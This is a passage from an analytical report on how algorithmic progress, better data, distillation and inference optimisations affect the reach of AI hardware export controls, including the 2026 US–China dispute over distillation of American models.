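The combined gain from the supposedly compute-independent improvements fell from 3.5-fold to 1.8-fold when the model roughly doubled in size, so they may favour small developers even more than their label implies. However, two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and neither of the compute-dependent methods outperformed the unmodified model in either test. Sanderson and colleagues conclude that hardware controls can't stop all progress. A single improvement that works in small runs is enough to support that conclusion,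 but the experiments don't show how much progress such improvements would allow.

Their other example is DeepSeek-V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It took 2.8 million chip-hours to train, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million on better chips and performed no better. Still, 2.8 million chip-hours would take one chip more than 300 years. DeepSeek's chief executive has said that the ban on advanced chips, not money, has been the company's problem.

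"Little compute" can therefore mean very different amounts. The server room of 200 chips described earlier could perform about 6 × 10²² FLOP in nine days, more than the 2023 budget for which Gundlach's team calculated their 3,360-fold gain. Its owner already has the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, at a scale where both are valuable, and export rules can't undo that. But the owner can make those gains only once. Gundlach and his co-authors illustrate this with a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models. The series improves by about 63 percent a year when measured against an LSTM, but under their assumption of a constant twofold gain over an ordinary transformer, it doesn't improve on that transformer any further after the first step.

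So the owner of that server room can't count on progress continuing at the historical rate. If the next important method only starts to help at 10²⁶ FLOP, it will widen the gap between this owner and frontier developers. Forethought likewise concludes that a fixed legal cap on the size of training runs would remain effective for longer than the usual threefold-a-year estimate implies. The same reasoning is also used in the debate over whether AI systems could rapidly improve themselves on a fixed stock of chips.

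### Better data

Most of the usable progress may not come from architecture. Epoch AI has suggested that better data may account for most of what researchers call algorithmic progress. An experiment published in September 2026 tested this for small models. The researchers took one openly published training recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025. They started with the GPT-2 recipe and a collection of web pages recommended by Reddit users, and ended with the OLMo 2 recipe and UltraFineWeb, a much larger and more carefully filtered collection. They trained models on different combinations of recipe and dataset, then tested them on ten sets of fairly easy questions.

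At 10¹⁹ FLOP, which takes one data-centre chip about seven hours, the newer data raised compute efficiency 12.0-fold and the newer recipes only 3.7-fold. As in Gundlach's ablations, the two gains don't simply multiply. Together they raised efficiency about 15-fold over the six years, or 1.57-fold a year.

Small developers can download the public datasets instead of crawling the web themselves and running trials to find out which filters work. The gain also appeared in models small enough to train on a single chip, so developers don't need a large cluster to benefit from it.

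Gundlach's team capped the gain from data at threefold, partly because the historical web datasets in one large comparison mostly fell within that range. They also measured loss on a fixed body of text, which can miss data that make a model better at answering questions. But question sets are biased too. One of the newer datasets, which includes patents, program code and parliamentary debates, scored worse than the 2019 web pages, probably because little of its content helped on the tests.

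The advantage of carefully selecting training data may also shrink as models grow. Junk text takes up capacity that a small model needs for useful material, while a large model has enough capacity to learn from both. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, trained models on a 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and on five filtered versions of the same sample. The unfiltered text gave the worst results with little compute, but the best with enough compute to train models of at least 330 million parameters on many passes through the sample. The larger models even learned something from added documents whose words the researchers had shuffled.

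That result does little to reduce the value of filtering today, because the compute at which unfiltered text overtakes filtered text depends on how much text there is. For a pool of 240 trillion tokens, close to what a leading developer might draw on, Mohri and colleagues estimate that unfiltered text could overtake a standard filter at about 10³⁰ FLOP. Forethought puts today's largest training runs at about 10²⁶ FLOP, ten thousand times less. Filtering should therefore still help everyone now training models, though probably by a shrinking margin for the largest developers. It helps developers with the least compute most.

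Small developers face other limits on what they can gain from data. Filters select from a finite stock of web text, so their gains must eventually run out. Leading companies also commission data from human experts and generate more with their own models, and they publish neither. A small developer can obtain some of the value of that unpublished data only by querying the finished models.

### How distillation works

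The developer of a small "student" model usually starts with a list of questions, often ones with checkable answers. A stronger "teacher" model writes a solution to each, and the developer discards any that are wrong or badly written. The student then trains on the remaining solutions as it would on any other text, by predicting each next token.

Distillation takes much less compute than reinforcement learning, the method developers use to teach reasoning without a teacher model, because the student gets a worked solution to every problem. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts each problem many times, a program checks the results, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Most of the compute goes into generating attempts, many of which fail. A model that never succeeds has nothing to learn from, which is why Forethought suspects that reinforcement learning is itself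 scale-dependent.

DeepSeek compared the two methods in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper on its first major reasoning model. The company used R1 to produce 800,000 training examples and trained smaller open-weight models on them without any reinforcement learning. It also trained one of the same starting models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters, using more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning without R1's examples. The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved.

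| Test | 32B model, distilled from R1 | 32B model, reinforcement learning | R1, the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 72.6 | 47.0 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 94.3 | 91.6 | 97.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 62.1 | 55.0 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 57.2 | 40.2 | 65.9 |

The distilled model scored higher on every test, with the widest margins on the hardest mathematics and on programming. DeepSeek concluded that small models trained by reinforcement learning alone need enormous computing power and may still not match distilled ones. In early trials with a 7-billion-parameter model and a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, reinforcement learning had brought no meaningful improvement. The models wrote longer answers and began to repeat themselves.

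Distillation takes so little compute that almost anyone could do it. If each of the 800,000 examples were 5,000 tokens long, training a 32-billion-parameter model on them once would take about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP. A single data-centre chip could do that in about three weeks, and 200 chips could do it in under three hours. Training a model of that size on 15 trillion tokens would take nearly 4,000 times as much compute.

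Distillation thus partly offsets the disadvantage of small scale. A large developer can discover a skill using a method that works only in large models, and a small developer can then copy the skill into a small model where that method would have failed.

But the student still has to start from a capable model, and Alibaba had already paid to pretrain Qwen2.5. A small student also learns a narrow skill with checkable answers much more easily than broad knowledge. DeepSeek's smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved 28.9 percent of the AIME problems, three times as many as OpenAI's GPT-4o. On graduate-level science it scored 33.8 percent to GPT-4o's 49.9, and on programming it solved about half as many problems as GPT-4o.

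### The dispute over China's progress

Chinese companies' reliance on this method became a diplomatic issue in 2026. In a joint advisory on September 8, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of distilling American models on an industrial scale since late 2024. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies listed which American models each company had targeted and how it had disguised its requests. In a passage that CyberScoop quotes, the agencies call distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy.

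China rejected the charge the next day. The foreign ministry called it unfounded and attributed the country's progress to self-reliance (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). The commerce ministry said distillation is a neutral technique used by developers everywhere, including in the US, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used it as a pretext for new restrictions (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). A hostile commentary on the Chinese news site ifeng objects that the agencies published no evidence that outsiders could check (刘, 2026, *三大美国情报机构围剿中国AI，外交部商务部接连回击*).

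That objection is partly fair, but the accusation that Chinese developers train on the outputs of American models doesn't rest only on the agencies' word. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, as reported in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In one paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University describe selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translating them with another OpenAI model and using the resulting 10,750 examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. Alibaba's own researchers have described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material in languages other than Chinese. A former Alibaba engineer explained that this appeals to a company short of chips because it pays for one expensive answer and can reuse it in training indefinitely.

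Accounts differ on how much distillation contributes. A US official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

刘 recounts Anthropic's complaint in February that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had held more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages more than 5 million per company, several times the 800,000 examples that turned ordinary small models into strong reasoners. The September advisory reports billions of tokens. Pretraining a large model takes trillions, so outputs on this scale could not have replaced the web text that gives Chinese models most of their knowledge. But they could well have shaped how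 those models reason, write code and use tools, which is much of what recent benchmarks measure.

No published evidence can settle the matter, since nobody has trained the same Chinese models with and without the American outputs. Each side also has a reason to exaggerate. The agencies' account supports stricter controls, and the companies would rather take credit for their own engineering. The "main reason" claim is less plausible in general than the companies' account, because a distilled model still requires competent large-scale pretraining. It may be closer to the truth about how quickly Chinese companies match each new skill in American models.

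### If there were no frontier model to copy

Distillation passes on a model's abilities without adding to them. DeepSeek's six students ranged from 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, and none matched R1 on any test when each model had one attempt per problem. If the leading developers stopped releasing better models, developers who relied on distillation would approach the level of the last available teacher and then have to find improvements themselves. The Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers similarly warned that relying heavily on their own method could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

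Followers could still make some progress, because reasoning skills can evidently emerge without a stronger model to imitate. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from the base model of DeepSeek-V3 by reinforcement learning alone, without a teacher's worked solutions. It solved 77.9 percent of the AIME problems, compared with 39.2 percent for the standard V3. V3's pretraining data may have already contained text from American models, however, and according to 刘, the advisory accuses DeepSeek of using distillation for V3. This is less of a concern in a smaller experiment, where DeepSeek applied the same method to a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model that Alibaba had released in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's o1 became the first public reasoning model. Its AIME score rose to 22.3 percent, while Alibaba's own instruction-trained version scored 7.9. Distillation produced a far larger gain, bringing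 a model of the same size to 55.5 percent.

The speed of progress without stronger models to learn from is harder to estimate. The September experiment on data and recipes found 1.57-fold a year, and Gundlach's analysis of the NanoGPT contest found about 2.2-fold with better data included. At those rates, a developer would need three to five years to make up for a tenfold cut in compute. With stronger models to learn from, it would take nine months to a year, assuming the 10-fold to 20-fold annual rate that seems most defensible for catching up. This comparison is rough because the slower figures come from very small models and leave out reinforcement learning, so they probably understate what a well-equipped follower could do alone. Both figures also include some outside help, since they rely on methods that well-funded laboratories discovered and published.

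In practice, an interruption would also be less complete than in this comparison. American companies could block more of the accounts that collect their models' answers, and White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios predicts that better detection will leave companies that build on distillation in a fragile position, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). But Chinese companies would keep the answers they already have, and they publish strong open-weight models of their own. Hsiao's *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (2026) describes prominent American developers building on Chinese models.

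Losing access to American teacher models would therefore be a serious setback for a state trying to overtake the frontier, and scarce compute would again limit how fast it could advance. The loss would barely affect a small group that wants only an existing capability, because it can use any open-weight model as a teacher on its own hardware, without an account that anyone could block.

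## How far running a trained model can be made cheaper

Anyone who copies an ability into a small model, or downloads a large one, still needs a machine that can run the model. Software can reduce the hardware needed in several ways, each with a limit. Some of these methods help a person with one computer, while others mainly help a data centre with thousands of customers.

### Memory and speed

The memory a model needs is its number of parameters times the bytes each parameter takes. A 32-billion-parameter model, the size of the best-known model DeepSeek distilled from R1, needs 64 gigabytes (GB) at 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter. At 4 bits, it needs 16 GB and fits on a gaming graphics card with 24 GB of memory.

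Speed usually depends on memory too. A model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to fetch every weight that the calculation uses. For a single user, therefore,

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth / bytes read per token

where bandwidth is the amount of data the chip can fetch per second. A good gaming card fetches about 1,000 GB per second, so it can write at most 62 tokens per second with the 16 GB model, far faster than anyone reads. The arithmetic for each token takes less than a millisecond and fetching the weights takes 16, so the card's processors are idle most of the time.

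Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July 2026, is at the other extreme of open-weight models. The developer's own description, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, of which the model uses 104 billion for each token. At 4 bits per parameter, the weights take 1.4 terabytes (TB), or about 1.5 TB with the scaling factors the format requires. That would fill the memory of more than 60 gaming cards.

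A single server can hold K3. AMD, which competes with Nvidia in AI chips, describes running the model on eight of its MI355X chips, which together have about 2.5 TB of memory and 64 TB per second of memory bandwidth. K3 reads about 52 GB per token, so this bandwidth limits it to roughly 1,200 tokens per second.

Real systems fall well short of such ceilings. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) fitted a similar calculation to 111 test runs of an earlier Kimi model on Nvidia chips. The chips achieved about 30 percent of their rated bandwidth, and each token took a further fixed 5 milliseconds. If AMD's server performed equally well, K3 would generate about 130 tokens per second for one user. Better low-level code could recover some of the lost speed.

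For commercial use, Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips, far more than one server holds, and has published no minimum, according to the cloud company Northflank. The larger number makes sense because a provider can serve many customers each time the chips read the model's weights. Epoch AI calculated that a rack of 72 Nvidia chips could in theory read all 500 GB of weights in Kimi K2.6, a trillion-parameter model, in 0.87 milliseconds. That time is the same however many users are waiting for their next token. The rack's total output keeps rising until it serves about 870 users at once, when the speed of arithmetic becomes the limit.

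Someone running a private copy can't split the cost of reading the model's weights with other users. Hardware controls therefore restrict large-scale secret use much more than a single secret copy.

### Storing each parameter in fewer bits

Four bits can represent only 16 different values, so engineers divide the weights into small groups and give each group its own scaling factor, which fits the 16 values to that group's range. Rounding a finished model this way introduces errors. Developers can reduce them by simulating the rounding during training, so that the network adjusts to it. Moonshot did this for K3 from the start of post-training.

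Digital Applied, a technology consultancy, reports that Moonshot's earlier K2 Thinking ran about twice as fast at 4 bits as at 8 and needed half the memory, with no loss of quality. The speed and memory gains are about what we would expect, since halving the bytes halves both the space they take up and the time needed to read them. The claim about quality is harder to check without the test results.

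But developers can use this saving only once. Enthusiasts used to shrink 16-bit releases fourfold. K3 is already released at 4 bits, so even reducing it to 1 bit would shrink it only another fourfold.

Quality would probably suffer long before that. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) cites experiments in which language models stored 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. If a model has filled that capacity, compressing it to 2 bits per parameter would erase some of that knowledge.

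### Using fewer parameters per token

K3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 896 specialised sub-networks, or experts, and it selects 16 of them for each token. A model of the same size that used all its parameters for every token would need 27 times as much arithmetic and, when serving a single user, would have to read 27 times as many parameters from memory.

A mixture-of-experts design saves no memory, because the next token may need any of the experts. The experts that a given token doesn't use are still useful to the model. Li tested models on obscure facts and found that total parameters explained 67 percent of the variation in mixture-of-experts models' scores, while the parameters used per token explained 41 percent. On a busy server, different customers' tokens call on different experts, so the chips read nearly all the weights and the design mainly saves arithmetic.

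Small models gain less from a mixture-of-experts design. In the price data from *The Price of Progress*, mixture-of-experts models gave the best value at moderate and high scores, while ordinary "dense" models were cheaper at the lowest scores. The researchers suspect that an expert stops being useful below a certain size. They also warn that the mixture-of-experts models in their sample were often newer, so other improvements may explain part of the difference.

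The design has mixed effects on hardware controls. It makes the best open-weight models too large to fit in a gaming card's memory, but it also lets them run fast enough from much slower and cheaper memory.

### Moving weights to slower memory

A computer's main memory costs far less per gigabyte than the memory on an AI chip, and a solid-state drive costs even less. A user can keep most of the weights in either one and fetch them as needed, which gives the same answers more slowly. The table uses the speed formula to calculate tokens per second for one user at typical bandwidths.

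| Where the weights are | Bandwidth | 32-billion-parameter model | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight AMD AI chips | 64,000 GB/s | 4,000 | 1,200 |
| One gaming card | 1,000 GB/s | 62 | does not fit |
| Main memory of a large server | 500 GB/s | 31 | 10 |
| Main memory of a desktop computer | 100 GB/s | 6 | does not fit |
| Fast solid-state drive | 10 GB/s | 0.6 | 0.2 |

These figures are upper limits, but they show where the method stops being practical. K3 would take five seconds per token when run from a drive, so a reasoning model's 20,000-token answer would take more than a day. A server with 2 TB of ordinary memory and no AI chip could write ten tokens per second at best, which is slow for a business but tolerable for someone who needs only a few answers. Digital Applied gives similar requirements for K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model, which needs more than 512 GB of main memory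 and a graphics card with at least 32 GB.

Long inputs are slow on such a machine because the model processes all the input tokens together, which makes arithmetic speed the limit. K3 needs about 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP to read a 100,000-token document. An ordinary server processor that sustains 10¹³ FLOP per second would take more than half an hour to read it before writing the first word.

### Drafting tokens with a small model

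Fetching the weights takes the same time whether the chip uses them for one token or for several. Speculative decoding takes advantage of this by having a small "draft" model guess the next few tokens, which the main model then checks in one pass. The main model keeps the guesses before the first one it rejects, then generates the next token itself. With a suitable rule for accepting guesses, the output is as good as if the main model had written every token.

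If the draft model guesses *k* tokens and the main model accepts each with probability *p*, one pass produces on average

(1 − *p*^(*k*+1)) / (1 − *p*)

tokens. With four guesses and an 80 percent chance of acceptance, that is 3.4 tokens per pass. Eight guesses raise it only to 4.3, and no number of guesses can take it past 5, because the chance that every guess so far was right keeps shrinking. Going further requires a better draft model, and a better one is usually larger and slower.

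Epoch AI reports that the best current versions of speculative decoding triple the speed at which a model generates text for a given number of users. Total output rises only 1.6-fold to 2-fold, because drafting doesn't speed up the processing of inputs. The method stops helping when a server has so many users that its processors are already busy. It suits small operators unusually well, because a private user's processors are mostly idle. The benefit is smaller for mixture-of-experts models, because the guessed tokens may need different experts, so the chip has to fetch more weights.

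### Compressed and sparse attention

A transformer stores its results for earlier tokens in the KV cache (for "keys and values") so that it doesn't have to recalculate them for each new token. The cache grows with the length of the text, and the chip has to read it again for each new token.

On a gaming card, the cache soon limits both how much text the model can handle and how fast it runs. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B stores about 260 kilobytes per token at 16 bits. The 8 GB left over on a 24 GB card can hold about 30,000 tokens, enough for a long conversation but not for an agent working through a large body of code. When the cache is full, the card reads 24 GB per token instead of 16, and its maximum speed drops from 62 to about 42 tokens per second.

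Newer designs store much less. Kimi K2.6 compresses the record into a shorter list of numbers, a technique known as multi-head latent attention. Epoch AI calculates that it stores only 35 kilobytes per token at 8 bits, though it has about thirty times as many parameters as the Qwen model. The compression means the attention step takes about four times as much arithmetic for each token generated, but this is usually worthwhile because memory is the bottleneck when a model generates text.

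K3 goes further by replacing the growing record with a fixed-size summary in 69 of its 93 layers. The other 24 keep a compressed record of every token. This cuts the growing part of the cache to about a quarter of what it would be if every layer kept such a record. A fixed-size summary loses detail as the text gets longer, so developers keep some layers that record every token. *Does the Mixer Matter?* (2026) reports that in Moonshot's tests of an earlier model, three summary layers for every layer that recorded every token worked best for a given amount of compute. K3 has nearly the same ratio.

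Sparse attention keeps the full record but reads only the parts that seem relevant to the next token. This saves time but usually no memory, and the model will miss anything the selection step wrongly skips.

### What prices show

Companies rarely disclose how they run their models, so researchers use prices to estimate the combined effect of all these methods. *The Price of Progress* uses archived price lists from April 2024 to November 2025, together with the number of tokens each model used on three benchmarks. For each benchmark the researchers fitted

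log(price) = β₀ + β₁ · logit(score) + β₂ · *t*

Here the price is the cost of running the whole benchmark, and *t* is time. The logit stretches the scale near 0 and 100 percent, where scores are hardest to change. The coefficient β₂ measures how fast the price falls at a fixed score. The main analysis leaves out any model that an earlier model had beaten on both score and price.

| Benchmark | Fall in price per year, all models (90% interval) | Open-weight models only | Open-weight, without hardware gains |
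|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3× (2.4–11.5) | 4.6× | 3.2× |
| AIME (mathematics) | 11.7× (5.3–25.9) | 4.7× | 3.3× |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 4.7× (0.7–32.2) | too few models | too few models |

The open-weight figures matter most here because any cloud company can offer an open-weight model, so competition keeps its price close to the cost of running it. The price of a private model can fall just because its owner accepts a smaller profit. The last column also removes the effect of cheaper hardware, which the researchers put at 30 percent a year. They attribute the remaining price decline, about 3-fold a year, to algorithmic progress, broadly defined to include better data, distillation and mixture-of-experts designs.

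That rate holds only for the best-value models. Among all open-weight models, the price of a given science score fell just 1.2-fold a year, less than hardware improvements alone would produce. The rate also varied with ability, from 1.7-fold a year in the lowest range of science scores to 31-fold in the highest. For programming, the interval is wide enough to include no progress.

Epoch AI had earlier found much faster declines. Across six benchmarks, the price per token of matching past models fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task and the level of performance. The price of matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. In March 2023, GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens and answered 33 percent of those questions correctly. By December 2024, Microsoft's Phi 4 cost 12 cents and answered 53 percent.

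The main difference between the two studies is that Epoch AI's measures price per token, which doesn't reflect how many more tokens a reasoning model uses per question. Its data also cover an earlier period, April 2023 to March 2025, when prices may have been falling unusually fast. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) acknowledges that the older data leave out the effect of reasoning, and that developers who train for particular benchmarks probably distort them. It estimates instead that the cost of a fixed capability falls very roughly 5-fold to 10-fold a year, in line with *The Price of Progress*.

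Part of this decline comes from models that use fewer tokens. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to score 27 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Eight months later, GPT-5.2 reached that score with about 5 million. Each of its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold.

Token prices, unadjusted for model quality, have fallen more slowly. Du (2026) found in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* that they halved every 1.1 years for the cheapest class of models and every 1.55 years for the middle class, which is a 1.9-fold and a 1.6-fold drop per year. The models in each class also improve over time, so these rates understate how fast the price of a fixed level of ability is falling.

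The 3-fold rate is the best starting point for hardware controls, but it may be too high for a private user. Commercial prices reflect servers that process requests from hundreds of customers each time they read the model's weights. When a company finds a way to serve more people at once, its price falls, but someone running one copy at home gains nothing.

### The densing law

A private user benefits more directly when a smaller model can do the same work. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, tried to measure how fast this happens. They first established how scores on five benchmarks rise with size in a series of reference models. For any other model, they calculated how many parameters a reference model would need to get the same score, and divided that by the model's actual parameter count to get its "capability density". A model with a density of 2 scores as well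 as a reference model twice its size.

The densest models released since 2023 followed the line

ln ρ = *A* · *t* + *B*

where ρ is the highest density so far, *t* is time in days and *A* is about 0.007. Density therefore doubled about every 3.3 months. Later work, including Li's, cites 3.5 months, which amounts to 11-fold a year. Tan, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Condensing Law of Security Information*, note that the fit rests on 29 open-weight models, all without post-training.

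If this continued, a model that fits on a 24 GB gaming card would match K3 in less than two years. There are several reasons to doubt that.

Xiao and colleagues say that the rate depends on the choice of benchmarks and reference models. Because the line follows only the record-holders, it also favours small models trained with the benchmarks in mind. Developers often improve a small model by training it on far more text than its size would normally justify. This reduces the compute needed to run a model of a given ability but increases the compute needed to train it, so an increase in density isn't necessarily a gain in overall efficiency.

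Li argues, more fundamentally, that better training can pack skills such as reasoning and following instructions into fewer parameters, but can't do the same for facts. A model has to store the year an institution was founded, for example, because that year can't be worked out from anything else. Li tested this by asking models of many sizes and dates 1,400 factual questions, ranging from common knowledge to the work of little-cited researchers. If the densing law applied to facts, scores for models of a given size would have risen by about 1.3 percentage points a month. Across 100 open-weight models, the gain was 0.13 points a month, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

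At 2 to 4 bits per parameter, a 32-billion-parameter model can store at most 8 to 16 GB of facts, while one of K3's size can store 700 GB to 1.4 TB. A small model can make up for some of this difference by searching the internet or a collection of files, but only if it identifies what to look up and the information exists in written form. A small model on a home computer may therefore match a large one at mathematics or programming while storing far less information about specialised subjects.

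Epoch AI also questions whether small models can keep improving as agents. It thinks that models below a certain size probably can't have strong general abilities, however good their teacher, and notes that heavily distilled models seem to fail more often outside the tasks on which developers test them. Despite these limits, models that run on home hardware have so far trailed the frontier by a year or less on common benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025).

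### Why the best results keep getting more expensive

The cost of any fixed level of ability has been falling, but the cost of the best available performance has been rising. *The Price of Progress* estimates that running whichever model held the record on a benchmark became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year. Costs rose because the number of tokens new models use per task has grown faster than the cost per token has fallen. In an extreme case from 2024, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task running its o3 model on a set of visual puzzles.

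The philosopher Toby Ord argues that this burden will last. He thinks reinforcement learning improves models largely by teaching them to make good use of longer outputs, which users must pay for every time. He compared two charts that OpenAI published for o1. A hundredfold increase in the compute used for answering raised the model's mathematics score from about 20 to 80 percent, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33 to 66 percent. At that rate, matching the first improvement through training alone would take 10,000 times as much training compute.

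Epoch AI accepts much of this but considers the evidence thin, since the charts have few data points and no numbers on the compute axis. It also points out that the cost of any given task falls quickly. A task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $500 two years later if prices fell tenfold a year.

On the GPQA science questions, the record-holding models improved roughly twice as fast as models did when the cost of running the test was held constant. On competition mathematics and programming, they improved only 12 to 14 percent faster, perhaps because reinforcement learning has helped most in those subjects.

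Agents cost more to run because they work with long texts. Epoch AI calculated how many tokens per second all of Nvidia's newest chips could have produced at the end of 2025 if they ran Kimi K2.6. They could have produced 20 billion with 8,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 of output. With 128,000 tokens of input, as in long programming sessions, they could have produced 500 million, a fortieth as many.

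The largest open-weight models are also growing. K3 has nearly three times as many parameters as K2.6, which was the most capable open-weight model two months earlier. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) writes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that K3 gets less out of each reasoning token than American models do. Running the best open-weight model therefore takes more hardware than before, even though matching last year's abilities takes less.

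Across the industry, demand for tokens is growing faster than supply. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that token use was growing about 10-fold a year, while the world's capacity to produce tokens with a model of fixed size was growing 3.4-fold. In November, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that capacity for running agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while the chips' raw computing power had grown 2.6-fold. Even if capacity keeps growing 4.6-fold a year, companies that run large numbers of agents will keep needing more chips.

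A small user needs much less hardware. The gaming card from the first example could generate 5.4 million tokens a day at its maximum speed of 62 tokens per second. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's employees each use about a million output tokens a day, so one card could in principle supply five of them, as long as their tasks were short and a 32-billion-parameter model was good enough. The FrontierMath test would take the card eight days if the model used as many tokens as o4-mini, and less than one day if it used as many as GPT-5.2. A thousand agents running a model of this size around the clock would still need about a thousand cards, or a smaller number of data-centre chips that can share the work efficiently.

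## How much waste is left in existing code, and where the floor lies

A developer who can't get more chips can try to get more work out of the ones they have. Software slack is the gap between how fast a piece of code runs and how fast it could run on the same chip. If AI code had a lot of slack, a developer could greatly increase their effective computing power just by rewriting programs, and customs checks would not detect it.

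Ordinary software contains plenty of waste. For decades, chips improved so quickly that programmers could put ease of writing ahead of speed and rely on newer hardware to compensate, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *if transistors cant get smaller then coders have get smarter* (2020).

### From plain Python to 40 percent of a chip's peak

Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues (2020) give the best-known demonstration in *There's plenty of room at the Top*. They multiplied two large square matrices (tables of numbers), first with a four-line Python program and then with increasingly careful code. According to Mytton's *Paper notes*, rewriting the program in C made it 47 times faster, and the fully tuned version was 62,806 times faster than the Python original.

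*Revisiting Matrix Multiplication* (Schardl 2023), by a co-author of the article, lists the stages of a similar series of speedups for an MIT course. The last version ran 53,292 times faster than the first. Every version multiplies two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, which takes about 137 billion multiplications and additions.

| Version | Time in seconds | Gain over the version before | Share of the machine's peak speed |
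|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,042 | – | 0.0008% |
| Java | 2,387 | 8.8× | 0.007% |
| C | 1,156 | 2.1× | 0.014% |
| Loops in a better order | 178 | 6.5× | 0.09% |
| Compiler optimisation switched on | 55 | 3.3× | 0.3% |
| Work spread over all processor cores | 3.04 | 18× | 5.4% |
| Matrices split into blocks | 1.30 | 2.3× | 12.6% |
| Vector instructions chosen by the compiler | 0.70 | 1.9× | 23.5% |
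| Vector instructions written by hand | 0.39 | 1.8× | 41.7% |

Python is slow here because it interprets each instruction every time it runs, while a C compiler translates the whole program into machine instructions beforehand. Reordering the loops lets the processor read numbers in the order they are stored in memory, so each fetch brings in several numbers it needs. Splitting the matrices into blocks keeps a small part of the data in the processor's fastest memory until the program has finished with it. Vector instructions apply one operation to several numbers at once.

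Using plain Python as the baseline inflates the gain. PyPy's *Repeating a Matrix Multiplication Benchmark* (2018) calls the language completely unsuited to matrix multiplication and says exaggerated results are to be expected. A programmer who called Intel's mathematics library would have finished in 0.41 seconds without any tuning. AI developers do much the same when they write in Python, because PyTorch, the most widely used framework for neural networks, passes the matrix multiplications to a library that Nvidia's engineers have already optimised. Almost all of the 60,000-fold gain is therefore already in use.

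But new hardware can make code wasteful again. When Schardl moved the block version to a newer server with 48 cores, it fell from 12.6 percent of peak performance to 2.7 percent. Using the compiler's vector instructions raised that only to 3.6 percent. Rewriting the innermost part by hand raised it to 57.7 percent, compared with 49.2 percent for Intel's library.

### Why AI training has much less to gain

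Engineers judge training code by its utilisation, the share of a chip's rated peak used for the arithmetic the model needs. The data-centre chip in the earlier examples sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, 40 percent of its peak of about 10¹⁵. Meta reported 38 to 43 percent for Llama 3.1 405B. The chips spend the rest of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another.

If a run already uses a share *u* of the hardware's peak, perfect code can speed it up by a factor of at most 1/*u*. At 40 percent, the limit is 2.5-fold. With software improving threefold a year, developers get the same benefit from ordinary progress in log 2.5 / log 3 = 0.83 years, or ten months. They can't reach 100 percent in practice. Going from 40 to 60 percent would be an excellent result, and it equals less than five months of ordinary progress.

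This ceiling applies only when running the same arithmetic on the same chip. Developers can still find methods that need fewer operations, or use numbers with fewer bits, which chips process faster.

When serving a single user, Kimi K3 on AMD's server would realistically reach only about a ninth of the speed that memory bandwidth allows, so a private user has more to gain from tuning than a company with a well-run training cluster.

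The NanoGPT speedrun gives some direct evidence on training. Contestants compete on elapsed time, so they can win by reducing the number of operations or by running the same operations faster. Gundlach had Anthropic's Claude sort the records by type of innovation, such as architecture, optimiser or systems engineering. Architecture contributed the most, through changes such as a different activation function (the rule that turns a unit's input into its output) or extra connections that skip layers. The sorting is rough, because Claude had to give each record a single label and many records combine several changes.

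Gundlach then used AI models to estimate how many FLOP each record-setting run used. Between 2024 and 2026, using fewer FLOP explained nearly all of the time saved, and everything else combined gave a speedup of about 1.1-fold. The contest began with code that was already well tuned, so he also looked further back. Training the largest version of GPT-2 cost up to $50,000 in 2019, and Karpathy repeated it for $672 in 2024. Hardware had become about ten times cheaper and the new run needed a third of the FLOP, so better use of the chips would account for the remaining cost reduction of a little over twofold. Some inputs to this estimate could be wrong by a factor of four, so the true gain may have been negligible or fairly large.

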